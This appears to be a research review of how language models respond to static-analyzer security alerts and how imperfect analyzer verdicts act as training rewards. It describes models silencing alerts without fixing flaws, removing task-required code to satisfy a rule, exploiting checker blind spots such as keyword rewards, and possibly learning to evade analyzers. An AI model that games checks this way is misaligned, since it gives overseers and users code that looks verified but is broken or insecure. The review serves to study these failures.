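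The direct test would be to run the same agent on the same code with and without a static report, then check its findings with an independent oracle. OpenAI reports no such experiment in its post. In its own post, Semgrep claims its combined product finds up to eight times as many true vulnerabilities as the models alone, with half the false positives, but doesn't identify the code it tested or explain how it decided which findings were true.

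## What do models do when they are shown an analyzer's alerts?

Models usually remove the code that an alert points to, but the program often ends up no more secure, and sometimes it stops working. The best evidence comes from experiments by Lunghi and colleagues, who judged the results with oracles independent of the analyzers.

None of the experiments below changes a model's weights, so they can't show what a model would learn from training with an analyzer's verdicts as its reward.

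### How the alerts reach the model

Lunghi and colleagues tested two new methods, Comment and Steering, which interrupt the model while it is writing. Suppose the task is to calculate the value of an arithmetic expression that a user types in, and the model begins like this:

```python
def calculate(expression):
    # We will now evaluate the expression
    return eval(expression)
```

Semgrep checks the code after each line if the unfinished program can be parsed. It flags the third line because `eval` would run any Python code the user typed.

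**Comment** relies on the remark in the second line. The model has instructions to write one like it before each block of code. When Semgrep raises an alert, the software deletes everything after the last such remark before the flagged line and inserts a new one, so the model continues from here:

```python
def calculate(expression):
    # We will now evaluate the expression
    # I will avoid this issue: [Semgrep's message about eval]
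```

**Steering** deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the alert to the end of the user's message, with the rule's name, its CWE number, Semgrep's message and a recommended fix. GPT-5.2 wrote one recommendation per rule before the experiments began. The model is instructed to follow a recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task. If the same alert comes up again, the model restarts the program from the beginning. After five interruptions, it finishes with the analyzer switched off.

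The older methods run the analyzer only after the program is complete. FDSP, from Alrashedy and colleagues, has the model explain Bandit's report in plain language, propose several fixes and try each one until Bandit reports nothing. Lunghi and colleagues also ran a version with Semgrep instead of Bandit.

*PromSec* (Nazzal and Khreishah, 2024) uses Bandit's alerts less directly. A small neural network edits a graph of the program to reduce the number of weakness types that Bandit reports. Software turns the edited graph back into code, and the language model writes a prompt that might have produced that code. The new prompt yields a new program, and the cycle repeats without showing the model any alerts.

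**Self-Refine** is the control. The model reviews its own program without an analyzer and rewrites the code until it finds no more problems, so any improvement must come from the model's own review.

### DeepSeek's gains and losses

The methods had the best chance of helping on RiskyPy, whose tasks were chosen because they trigger alerts. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models:

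| Method | Works | Secure | Works and secure | Works and analyzer-clean | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1× |
| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 22.4% | 1.9× |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7× |
| FDSP with Bandit | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8× |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 71.7% | 88.6% | 61.6% | 58.4% | 8.5× |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 59.4% | 44.7% | 8.2% | 24.1× |
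| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3× |

Steering raised the share of programs that both work and are secure from 52.5% to 64.4%, a statistically significant gain. FDSP with Bandit and Self-Refine also raised this share significantly.

The "Secure" column makes the methods look better than they are because it includes programs that don't work. With Steering, the column rises by 23.3 points, but 11.4 of those points come from secure programs that are broken.

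Self-Refine came within a point of Steering without any analyzer, so DeepSeek could have found many of these flaws by itself. Steering was more efficient, using less than a tenth as many tokens as Self-Refine. Its time saving was smaller because the software has to stop and run Semgrep after every line. Steering took 9.6 times as long as the unguided model, compared with 18 times for Self-Refine. Lunghi and colleagues didn't test the alternative that needs the least computation, a prompt that simply asks for secure code.

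Comment and Steering use the same alerts, but with Comment the combined rate fell by 6.8 points, which was not significant. Steering also adds GPT-5.2's recommendation, so some of its gain may come from a stronger model's advice rather than the alert. However, *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which checked repaired web applications with functional tests and exploits, found that detailed reports did not necessarily guide repairs reliably.

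Neither Qwen model gained significantly from any method. With Steering, the share of Qwen2.5-72B's programs that were secure rose from 42.0% to 56.6%, but the share that worked fell from 82.6% to 62.6%, and the share that were secure and also worked fell from 34.7% to 30.6%.

The methods had less analyzer feedback to use on the other two benchmarks. On SecEvalPlus, where the analyzers flag about 5% of insecure programs, no method significantly improved any model. On BaxBench, every significant change in the combined rate was a decrease.

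### Twelve gains by one measure, two by the other

The four methods that pass alerts to the model are Comment, Steering and the two versions of FDSP. With three models, this gives 12 comparisons with unguided code on RiskyPy. Each cell below gives the percentage-point change in the share of programs that work and are analyzer-clean, then in the share that work and are secure according to the judge.

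| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | +24.7 / 0.0 | +12.3 / −6.8 | +28.8 / +0.5 |
| Steering | +21.9 / −2.7 | +47.0 / **+11.9** | +25.1 / −4.1 |
| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4 / −4.1 | +43.8 / **+13.7** | +27.9 / −4.1 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 / −4.1 | +48.4 / +9.1 | +29.7 / −4.6 |

All 12 comparisons show a significant gain by the first measure, so a researcher who relied on the analyzers would have concluded that every method worked on every model. By the second measure, only the two comparisons in bold show a significant gain, and seven of the 12 changes are negative.

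Some of this gap would appear even if the models' repairs were perfect. Of DeepSeek's 189 flagged working programs, the judge already considered 99 secure. Clearing the alerts on those 99 improves the first measure but can't improve the second. Errors by the judge also make real gains look smaller, and with only 73 tasks, a modest gain can easily be statistically insignificant.

For DeepSeek, Steering raised the share of working, analyzer-clean programs by 47.0 points, compared with 16.4 for Self-Refine. But the two methods produced nearly the same gain in working, secure programs (11.9 and 11.0 points), so Steering's additional 30 points or so of clean programs came with almost no additional security.

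Lunghi and colleagues suggest that optimising against an analyzer can sometimes make vulnerabilities less visible without fixing them. That is possible, but the results can be explained without it. When an analyzer flags secure and insecure programs at similar rates, as it does on RiskyPy, removing what it flags will often leave the real vulnerability untouched.

### What happened after each alert

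To see what Steering did in individual cases, Lunghi and colleagues looked at every program and every rule that had interrupted it. They compared the finished program with the one the model had written for the same task without guidance, and gave each pair of program and rule the first label that applied:

- **Did nothing:** the rule still flags the program, or the unguided program was already secure.
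- **Broke:** the unguided program worked and the guided one doesn't.
- **Already broken:** the unguided program didn't work.
- **Silenced:** the alert is gone and the program works, but it is still insecure.
- **Solved:** the alert is gone, and the program works and is secure.

An alert can be labeled Silenced even if the model fixed the flaw it described, because the oracle judges the whole program and a second flaw is enough for that label. For example, if a model correctly replaces an unsafe XML parser in a program that also lets visitors overwrite files, the XML alert counts as Silenced. The label therefore doesn't establish that the model hid the vulnerability. On RiskyPy, 8.6% to 12.1% of the pairs are Silenced, depending on the model, and Lunghi and colleagues don't report how many of those still contain the flaw that the alert described.

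The "Did nothing" label is also misleading. It is applied first, so it includes pairs in which the unguided program was secure and Steering broke it. The "Broke" figures therefore understate how often Steering breaks programs. On RiskyPy, DeepSeek had about 31 fewer working programs with Steering than without it, but only 5.5% of its pairs, at most 19, were labeled "Broke".

Subject to those limits, the results differ sharply between rules. Each cell gives the number of pairs Steering solved, the number it broke and the total.

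| What the rule flags | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's standard XML parser | 30 solved, 2 broke (99) | 9 solved, 6 broke (99) | 0 solved, 2 broke (33) |
| `eval` | 21 solved, 0 broke (33) | 2 solved, 23 broke (63) | 0 solved, 6 broke (19) |
| `pickle` | 7 solved, 2 broke (12) | 3 solved, 6 broke (14) | 1 solved, 4 broke (6) |
| Commands sent to a shell | 4 solved, 5 broke (45) | 1 solved, 3 broke (48) | 0 solved, 5 broke (18) |
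| Requests to a computed web address | 2 solved, 5 broke (73) | none | none |
| Listening on 0.0.0.0 | 0 solved, 18 broke (78) | 0 solved, 13 broke (82) | 0 solved, 7 broke (27) |

The XML rule is the only one that did more good than harm for two models. An attacker can crash some versions of the standard parser with a small file that expands until it fills the memory. A library called `defusedxml` refuses such files and offers the same reading functions, so the fix can be a single line:

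```python
import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET   # flagged
import defusedxml.ElementTree as ET  # replacement
```

Removing `eval` from the calculator is harder. Python has a safe function with a similar name, `ast.literal_eval`, but it accepts only fixed values such as numbers and lists, so it fails on `2 * (3 + 4)`. A model that makes this swap clears the alert but breaks the calculator. A proper repair has to parse the expression, check that it contains only numbers and arithmetic operators, and work out the result. DeepSeek usually repaired the program when `eval` was the problem. Qwen2.5-72B broke the program in more than a third of the pairs.

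Size doesn't explain the difference between the models. Qwen2.5-72B has five times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-Coder-14B but solved only 6.5% of its RiskyPy pairs, compared with 1.5% for the smaller model and 25.0% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek is also newer and comes from another developer, so the experiment can't show which of these differences matters. Lunghi and colleagues cite a similar result from *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), where weaker models gained little even from good security hints.

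These figures come from few rules and few tasks. Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted a model. The 99 XML pairs probably come from running the same 33 tasks three times, so DeepSeek's 30 solved pairs may cover about ten tasks.

### Removing an address that the task required

The last rule in the table never led to a repair, because there was nothing to repair. It is the Semgrep rule against the network address that BaxBench requires. A server that listens on that address, 0.0.0.0, accepts connections from other machines, and the tests depend on this. Here is an illustration:

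```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)    # required by the task, flagged by Semgrep
app.run(host="127.0.0.1", port=5000)  # no alert, but the tests can't connect
```

In 83 cases, the rule interrupted Steering and the unguided application had worked. The models removed the required address in 79 of them, although the prompt told them to ignore recommendations that conflicted with the task. Two of the three models removed it every time. Lunghi and colleagues use the term overcompliance for following an alert although the task requires the behaviour it flags.

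Developers, by contrast, are known to start ignoring alerts after seeing too many false alarms, which at least leaves working code unchanged.

Overcompliance can also look like better security. Steering reduced the share of DeepSeek's applications that were exploitable from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. With FDSP and Bandit, no exploit succeeded against DeepSeek's applications, but only 2.4% of them worked.

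The figure of 79 out of 83 probably reflects Steering's procedure as much as the models' behavior. Although the prompt allows a model to refuse, one that correctly keeps 0.0.0.0 gets the same alert again and has to restart the program, up to five times in all. The models also couldn't run their programs, so they couldn't discover that the server was unreachable. A coding agent that can run tests might notice this and change the address back.

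DeepSeek behaved differently when the alert was given as a comment in the code. With Comment, 68.3% of its BaxBench applications worked, slightly more than without guidance, and Semgrep still flagged 35.3% of them, so DeepSeek must have kept the address in most cases. Steering used the same alert but added a recommendation, which may explain the difference, though Lunghi and colleagues didn't test the recommendation separately.

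Models can also resist Steering. One rule flags requests to web addresses that the program computes while running, which many RiskyPy tasks require. DeepSeek kept the flagged code in 53.4% of those pairs. Perhaps it is easier for a model to refuse when obeying would make the task impossible. An application that fetches a page for the user can't work without the request, whereas changing a server's address is a tiny edit that looks harmless.

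The 83 cases probably come from no more than 28 tasks, and all concern one rule. They show that an instruction to put the task first can fail almost completely, but they don't show how often models overcomply in general.

### Loops with the same analyzer as guide and judge

Earlier studies reported much larger benefits from alerts. They mostly measured success with the analyzer that had guided the model.

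Alrashedy and colleagues tested FDSP on PythonSecurityEval, a set of 470 tasks they took from the programming site Stack Overflow. These are the shares of GPT-4's programs that Bandit, which had supplied the alerts, and CodeQL flagged:

| Method | Bandit | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 40.2% | 17.9% |
| Asking GPT-4 to find and fix security issues | 25.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4's own feedback | 24.8% | 8.7% |
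| Bandit's report | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| FDSP | 7.4% | 7.7% |

FDSP beat simply asking GPT-4 to fix its code by 17.7 points when the programs were checked with Bandit, but by only 1.9 points, or about nine programs, when they were checked with CodeQL. On the study's other two sets of tasks, CodeQL flagged fewer of GPT-4's programs after the simple request than after FDSP. With the two weaker models, FDSP beat the simple request in five of six CodeQL comparisons.

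Alrashedy and colleagues didn't check whether the repaired programs worked. They acknowledge that a repair might break a program and say that tests are hard to write for code that depends on databases and other outside systems.

*Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) did include tests of whether the programs worked. GPT-4o received alerts from Bandit and from Pylint, a tool that checks Python for errors and poor style, for up to ten rounds. The share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from about 44% to between 13% and 15%, while the share that passed the tests rose from about 37% to 47%. So showing a model alerts doesn't always make its code less likely to work. But GPT-4o was also told which tests had failed, and that may explain the higher pass rate.

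Their own example shows how an alert can disappear without a repair. GPT-4o had written a function that counts the rows in a database table, and Bandit flagged the query because the code pasted the table's name into it. GPT-4o replaced the name with a query parameter:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

The alert is gone, and Blyth and colleagues count the issue as resolved. But a query parameter can't replace a table name, so the database rejects this query every time. The function catches the error, prints a message and returns nothing.

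The loop is supposed to reject a change that makes a working program fail its tests. If the program was already failing, the loop keeps the version with fewer and less serious alerts. More than half of the programs still failed at the end, so for much of the sample the loop was only minimising alerts.

PromSec relied most heavily on a single tool. It tried to reduce the number of weakness types Bandit reported, and used that count both to decide when to stop and to measure success. Nazzal and Khreishah checked functionality mainly by comparing the graphs of the old and new programs. They also ran 20 programs on random inputs before and after the repairs, and all 20 behaved the same.

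Those 20 programs seem to have been unusually easy. When Lunghi and colleagues tested PromSec on RiskyPy, only one of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's 73 programs (1.4%) still worked afterward, down from 72.6%. They had to train their own network because the published code didn't include a trained one, so the test isn't an exact replication. The result still suggests that two programs with similar graphs can behave very differently.

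### Alerts that led to real repairs

Two studies from October 2026 used independent tests and got better results. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini five rounds of feedback on its solutions to CWEval's tasks and kept the benchmark's own tests hidden. The table shows how many percentage points the solutions improved with each kind of feedback, measured by that feedback's own verdict and by the hidden tests.

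| Source of feedback | Gain by its own verdict | Gain on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| A language model that reads the code | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Security tests written by a language model | 11.8 | −1.7 |
| FALCON, the method Le and colleagues propose | 33.3 | 25.2 |

FALCON runs attack scripts against the program and evaluates what happens, so it isn't a static analyzer. CodeQL's gain is small, but the hidden tests confirm it, and CodeQL is the only feedback source here whose own results didn't overstate the improvement. The model-based judge did far worse, which makes it unlikely that five rounds of rewriting alone would have produced CodeQL's gain.

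This is the opposite of the pattern on RiskyPy, but the two results are compatible. Le and colleagues used a newer model and CodeQL, which tends to raise fewer false alarms than Semgrep. They also didn't select tasks because they had triggered alerts. The evidence is thin, though, because 6.7 points is eight tasks if the experiment included all 119 of CWEval's tasks.

*SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) inserts warnings even earlier than Steering does. Reasoning models often draft a program in their chain of thought before they answer, and SecReason scans those drafts with Semgrep's engine. When a rule matches, it adds a short warning to the chain of thought, and the model continues reasoning.

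In one example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. It noted that `#` and `?` should not be allowed in the prefix, then wrote a check that allowed both. A user could enter `evil.com#` and send the request to `evil.com`, because the trusted domain would come after the `#` and no longer be part of the hostname. The model reread its draft and found nothing wrong. When it was shown a warning at the faulty check, it fixed the draft before answering.

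Han and colleagues tested these repairs on two models, using tasks where the unassisted models had produced vulnerable code. The share of runs that produced secure, working code rose from below 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%, according to the benchmarks' own tests. These are by far the largest independently measured gains from static rules, but they are a best case because Han and colleagues had calibrated the rules to these models' mistakes. An ordinary ruleset would miss many of those flaws and raise more false alarms. When rules wrongly flagged secure code, SecReason broke fewer programs than repairing the finished code did.

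Even accurate rules can miss damage that a model does while rewriting code. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o revise programs over ten rounds, with and without a static analyzer as a gate that rejected any revision that added an alert. In 20.8% of the revision histories with the gate and 12.5% of those without it, GPT-4o removed a safeguard, such as a function for checking input, without triggering a rule.

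Chen and colleagues conclude that the gate made matters worse. The difference could easily be chance, since it amounts to 20 histories against 12 if the comparison included all 96 of their GPT-4o histories. The result is also less certain because a language model did the final review. The gate probably didn't help because an analyzer often has nothing to flag when a check has been deleted, just as when it was never written.

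## What does an inaccurate verdict teach when it is the reward?

If a model earns a reward for every program that an analyzer doesn't flag, training pushes it toward secure code only when the analyzer flags insecure programs more often than secure ones. The size of that push is J, the analyzer's recall minus its false-positive rate. Even a clearly positive J may not be enough if the model already writes a kind of insecure code that the analyzer misses, because training can make that code more common.

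The evidence comes from theory and from experiments on arithmetic, mathematics and ordinary programming. None of the experiments below used a security analyzer as the reward.

### J is the average gap in reward

Suppose a program earns 1 if the analyzer raises no alert and 0 if it raises one. The average reward for any set of programs is then the share that the analyzer leaves unflagged:

- average reward of secure programs = 1 − false-positive rate
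- average reward of insecure programs = 1 − recall
- difference = (1 − false-positive rate) − (1 − recall) = recall − false-positive rate = J

The better of the two analyzers in the 100-program example had a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 10%. If its verdicts were the reward, secure programs would earn 0.9 on average and insecure ones 0.5. The other analyzer flagged half of the secure programs and half of the insecure ones, so both kinds would earn 0.5 on average and the reward would favour neither.

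With a positive J, training favours secure programs on average. At zero it has no preference, and with a negative J it favours insecure ones. These are the gaps for values measured earlier, against human labels, security tests and live exploits (J is calculated before rounding):

| Analyzer and programs | Average reward if secure | Average reward if insecure | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, GPT-4o's programs | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
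| Semgrep, GPT-4o's programs | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Semgrep and Bandit, DeepSeek on SecEvalPlus | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Semgrep and Bandit, DeepSeek on BaxBench | 0.64 | 0.68 | −0.03 |

The last two values are too close to zero to tell which way training on those verdicts would push a model. All four values also come from models that had not been trained on the analyzers' verdicts. Training changes which programs a model writes, so J can change even if the analyzer's rules stay the same.

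Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same gap for any checker that gives a reward of 0 or 1. Research on rewards uses "false positive" and "false negative" in the opposite sense from security analysis. A "false positive" is a bad answer that earns the reward, as when an analyzer misses a vulnerability. A "false negative" is a good answer that earns nothing, as when an analyzer raises a false alarm.

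### Eight programs for one task

A common training method is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Gupta and Joshi describe in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards. The model writes several answers to the same task, and GRPO subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. GRPO also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but some variants and the example below skip this step.

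Suppose a model writes eight versions of the customer lookup. The analyzer's rule recognises queries built with `%` or `+`, but not this one, which is just as vulnerable:

```python
query = "".join(["SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '", name, "'"])
```

| Program | Secure? | Flagged? | Reward | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3: passes the name as a query parameter | Yes | No | 1 | +0.5 |
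| 4: uses `%`, but only after checking the name against a fixed list | Yes | Yes (false alarm) | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5–7: uses `%` with no check | No | Yes | 0 | −0.5 |
| 8: uses `join` with no check | No | No (miss) | 1 | +0.5 |

Four of the eight programs earn the reward, so the mean is 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward leaves the secure programs with a total of 1.0 and the insecure ones with a total of -1.0. The average secure program scores 0.5 higher than the average insecure one. This gap equals J (a recall of 75% minus a false-positive rate of 25%), and the subtraction doesn't affect it because every reward falls by the same amount.

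On balance, the update pushes the model toward secure code. But it reinforces program 8 exactly as much as the three proper repairs, and it discourages program 4, which is safe.

Suppose that after some training the `join` version appears three times and the unchecked `%` version only once. Six programs now earn the reward, so the mean rises to 0.75. The secure programs gain 3 × 0.25 and lose 0.75, which totals zero, and so do the insecure ones. The analyzer hasn't changed, but its recall has fallen to 25%, the same as its false-positive rate, so J is zero.

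If the model comes to write only `join` versions and query parameters, all eight programs earn a reward of 1. Each reward then equals the mean, so training on this task stops with the vulnerability still in place.

### Comparisons within a task

The J values measured earlier pool programs from many tasks, whereas GRPO compares only programs written for the same task. An analyzer could therefore have a pooled J of 1, the best possible score, and still teach the model nothing. This would happen if it flagged every program for one task, all of them insecure, and no program for another, all of them secure, because all programs for the same task would get the same reward.

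The BaxBench result may be partly of this kind, because most of its flags probably come from the network-address rule in Flask programs. If all eight programs in a Flask group use the required address, they all earn zero and the update does nothing. If one program omits the address, nobody can reach the server it starts, but it earns 1 against a group mean of 0.125, so training strongly reinforces it.

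Firouzi and Ghafari had ten programs per task, enough to estimate J within tasks, but they report only pooled figures. Their J values could therefore overstate or understate what a model would learn from CodeQL or Semgrep.

Because flags are rare, many groups also have no flagged program to compare with the others. On SecEvalPlus, the analyzers flagged 3.5% of DeepSeek's working programs. If those flags fell at random, about 75% of groups of eight programs would contain no flagged program. The true share is probably higher, because a rule that matches one program for a task often matches others for the same task.

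*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured this clustering for a checker of mathematical answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, gave eight answers to each question. The checker's errors on answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight answers held about as much information about its errors as 1.7 independent ones. Gupta and Joshi point out that part of the correlation may arise because some questions are harder both to answer and to check.

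### Random errors mostly slow learning

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if its probability also depends on the task or on what the answer contains, as when a checker accepts every answer that includes a certain word.

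Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO behaves when the errors are random. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers to a task that are bad, and let σ be the standard deviation of their rewards. In the simplest version of their model,

speed at which *p* falls = learning rate × (J ÷ σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

Only J can be negative, so its sign determines whether the model improves or gets worse. The speed is also zero when *p* is 1. If a model never writes a secure program for some task, there are no secure programs for the reward to reinforce.

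Applying the equation to the measured values gives a rough estimate. If the analyzers' errors on GPT-4o's programs were random, training on CodeQL's verdicts would at first reduce the share of insecure programs about 28% as fast as training on perfect verdicts, and training on Semgrep's would reduce it about 22% as fast.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. Unit tests supplied the correct verdicts, and the researchers flipped some of them at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. These are the averages of five runs:

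| Bad programs rewarded (misses) | Good programs not rewarded (false alarms) | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes when J is zero, as predicted. Even at a J of −0.1, the model lost nearly all of its ability. Rad and colleagues suspect the loss was worse because some answers grew too long, and the training software cut them off and gave them no reward.

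At a J of 0.3, misses did more damage than false alarms, and Rad and colleagues conclude that misses are especially dangerous. That may not hold for security analyzers. Their model started with few correct programs, so the rewards for wrong programs easily outweighed the rewards for correct ones. When only 39% of programs are bad, as in Firouzi and Ghafari's sample, the same equation gives slightly faster learning from a checker that misses 70% of bad programs than from one that rejects 70% of good ones.

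Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that when J is positive, errors delay the final result but don't change it. Their runs stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to confirm this. But if training penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as developers often do to keep training stable, the theory predicts that the share of bad answers will settle between its starting value and zero. The smaller J is, the closer the share stays to its starting value.

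In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) also found that models tolerate many random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and reversed every test result for some groups of programs. Reversing 20% of the groups lowered the average score by less than one percentage point, although the 95% confidence interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points. Reversing 30% lowered it by about two points.

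Reversing individual programs' results seemed to do more harm than reversing the results of whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of the results, the best score fell by 3.6 points for individual programs and 0.9 for groups, but they ran the comparison for individual programs only twice. Reversing a whole group makes its update point exactly the wrong way, but the updates from the other 90% of groups still point the right way.

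Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model returned to a problem, and they note that this doesn't represent a checker with persistent blind spots. A static analyzer normally gives the same program the same verdict every time.

Some results don't fit the theory even when the errors are random. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in one experiment when 30% of the verdicts were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark after training with completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Other models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but Qwen may have seen some of the benchmark's problems before.

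If a model writes safer code after training on an analyzer's verdicts, the verdicts may not be the reason. A second training run with random rewards would help determine whether they are.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

An analyzer's errors are systematic as Egashira and colleagues define the term, because they depend on what the code contains. They mention static analyzers as a reason to study such errors, but their experiments used sums of decimal numbers, which let them compare every faulty reward with the correct one.

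Gupta and Joshi trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which solved roughly 20% of the sums at first and about 90% after training with correct rewards. Random errors in the rewards only delayed the improvement. In other runs, any answer containing a chosen word earned the full reward. They report final scores of 85.6% with correct rewards, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

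The two words had such different effects because the model had different habits when using each one. It put "Certainly" at the start and then mostly worked out the sum correctly, but when it used "python", it wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented output, and stopped doing the arithmetic.

Rad and colleagues' rule about the sign of J fails here. Correct answers always earned the reward, so J was never negative, yet the model lost almost all its ability. Rad and colleagues assume that all wrong answers have the same chance of being rewarded, but here wrong answers containing "python" were always rewarded.

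The same thing could happen with an analyzer. Suppose a model writes 90 programs in its usual way, of which 45 are secure and unflagged and 45 are insecure and flagged. It writes another 10 with the `join` pattern, all insecure and unflagged. The analyzer flags 45 of the 55 insecure programs and none of the secure ones, so J is 0.82, far better than any value measured for CodeQL or Semgrep. But the average reward is 0.5 for the usual programs and 1 for those with the `join` pattern. Unless the usual programs become safer quickly, training will make `join` more common.

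Egashira and colleagues found that the result can be partly predicted from how often the rewarded pattern appears before training and from its conditional advantage, meaning whether answers that contain it are better or worse than the model's other answers. Patterns that came with worse answers led to collapse if they were common, but rare ones usually disappeared before the model learned to exploit them. Patterns that came with better answers spread, and performance levelled off too early because almost every answer earned the reward.

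This suggests that an obscure trick for avoiding a rule may be less dangerous than an ordinary mistake that the analyzer misses. Such misses are common, as CodeQL's low recall on GPT-4o's programs showed. But the prediction comes from short word patterns in arithmetic answers, and nobody seems to have tested it on vulnerabilities.

A lower error rate doesn't guarantee a better result. In one run, Egashira and colleagues rewarded wrong answers close to the correct number on either side. In another, they rewarded only those on one side, which halved the range of wrong answers that could earn the reward. The second reward produced worse models, probably because it consistently pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

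Systematic false alarms did less damage. When the reward rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language-identification software. Both still learned to do the sums, although more slowly. Similarly, a model could probably learn to replace a harmless code pattern that gets flagged with another safe one, unless the task requires the flagged code, as with the network address in BaxBench.

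Models don't exploit every blind spot. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, faulty unit tests accepted some incorrect Python programs. This inflated training scores but didn't reduce accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps. They also describe a checker for logic puzzles, which is more like a static analyzer because it follows fixed rules and tests only part of what its designers wanted. Models were supposed to find a general rule that explained some examples, but the checker tested only how the examples were labelled. From about step 250, the models' scores kept rising while their real performance stalled, because they had begun to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule.

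Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. The evidence in their survey comes mainly from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a version of Qwen. They also say that no theory of GRPO yet covers errors that depend on the content of an answer, which is the kind an analyzer makes. Their table of training results covers answer checkers, unit tests, judge models and test programs that a model can overwrite, but no security analyzers.

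### A positive J can hide a class that gets worse

An analyzer can also have a positive J overall while giving no signal, or the wrong one, about a particular weakness. Suppose a model is trained on two classes of task, each with 50 insecure and 50 secure programs. Programs in the first class query a database, where the risk is SQL injection. Programs in the second class show private records, where the risk is a missing permission check. The table gives two possible results for the second class.

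| Class | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.70 |
| Missing permission check, unrelated alerts only | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.00 |
| Missing permission check, alerts on logging | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 | −0.20 |

In the first of these results, the analyzer has no useful rule for permission checks and raises only a few alerts about other things. J for all 200 programs is 45% minus 10%, or 0.35. Training would reduce SQL injections but would not teach the model to add permission checks.

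The negative value could arise if many of the secure programs log refused requests, including the visitor's name. A rule against putting user input in log files, like the one that raised most of the false alarms in Sajadi and colleagues' study, would flag those programs. It wouldn't flag a program that never refuses anyone, because that program has no refusals to log.

The overall J would still be 0.25 (45% minus 20%), slightly higher than CodeQL's and Semgrep's on GPT-4o's programs. Training would make database queries safer, but it would also teach the model to leave out the logging. The model might drop the permission checks too, because removing both earns the same reward as removing only the logging, which is enough to clear the alert.

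The overall J can also turn negative as training succeeds. Suppose the model learns to write every database query safely, the analyzer still flags 10% of those programs, and the other class hasn't changed yet. The only insecure programs left are the 50 without a permission check, and the analyzer flags five of them. It also flags 25 of the 150 secure programs, so recall is 10%, the false-positive rate is 17%, and J is −0.07.

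## Do models trained on analyzer verdicts learn to evade the rules?

No published experiment has yet shown a model learning to evade a security analyzer through training. It could happen, since analyzers miss some vulnerable code, which training can then reinforce, and coding models do exploit other imperfect checks. But the studies that trained models on analyzer verdicts weren't designed to detect evasion, and their results have several possible explanations.

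### What counts as evasion

A model has learned to evade an analyzer if training lowers the share of its programs that the analyzer flags, but the share that are insecure does not fall to match.

An alert can disappear because the model repaired the weakness, because it wrote the same weakness in a form that the rule doesn't cover, or because something in the program suppressed the alert. For example, most analyzers let programmers mark a line as an exception. Developers can prevent suppression fairly easily during training by making the analyzer ignore such marks and giving no reward for code that it can't parse. Uncovered forms are harder to deal with because nobody has a list of them.

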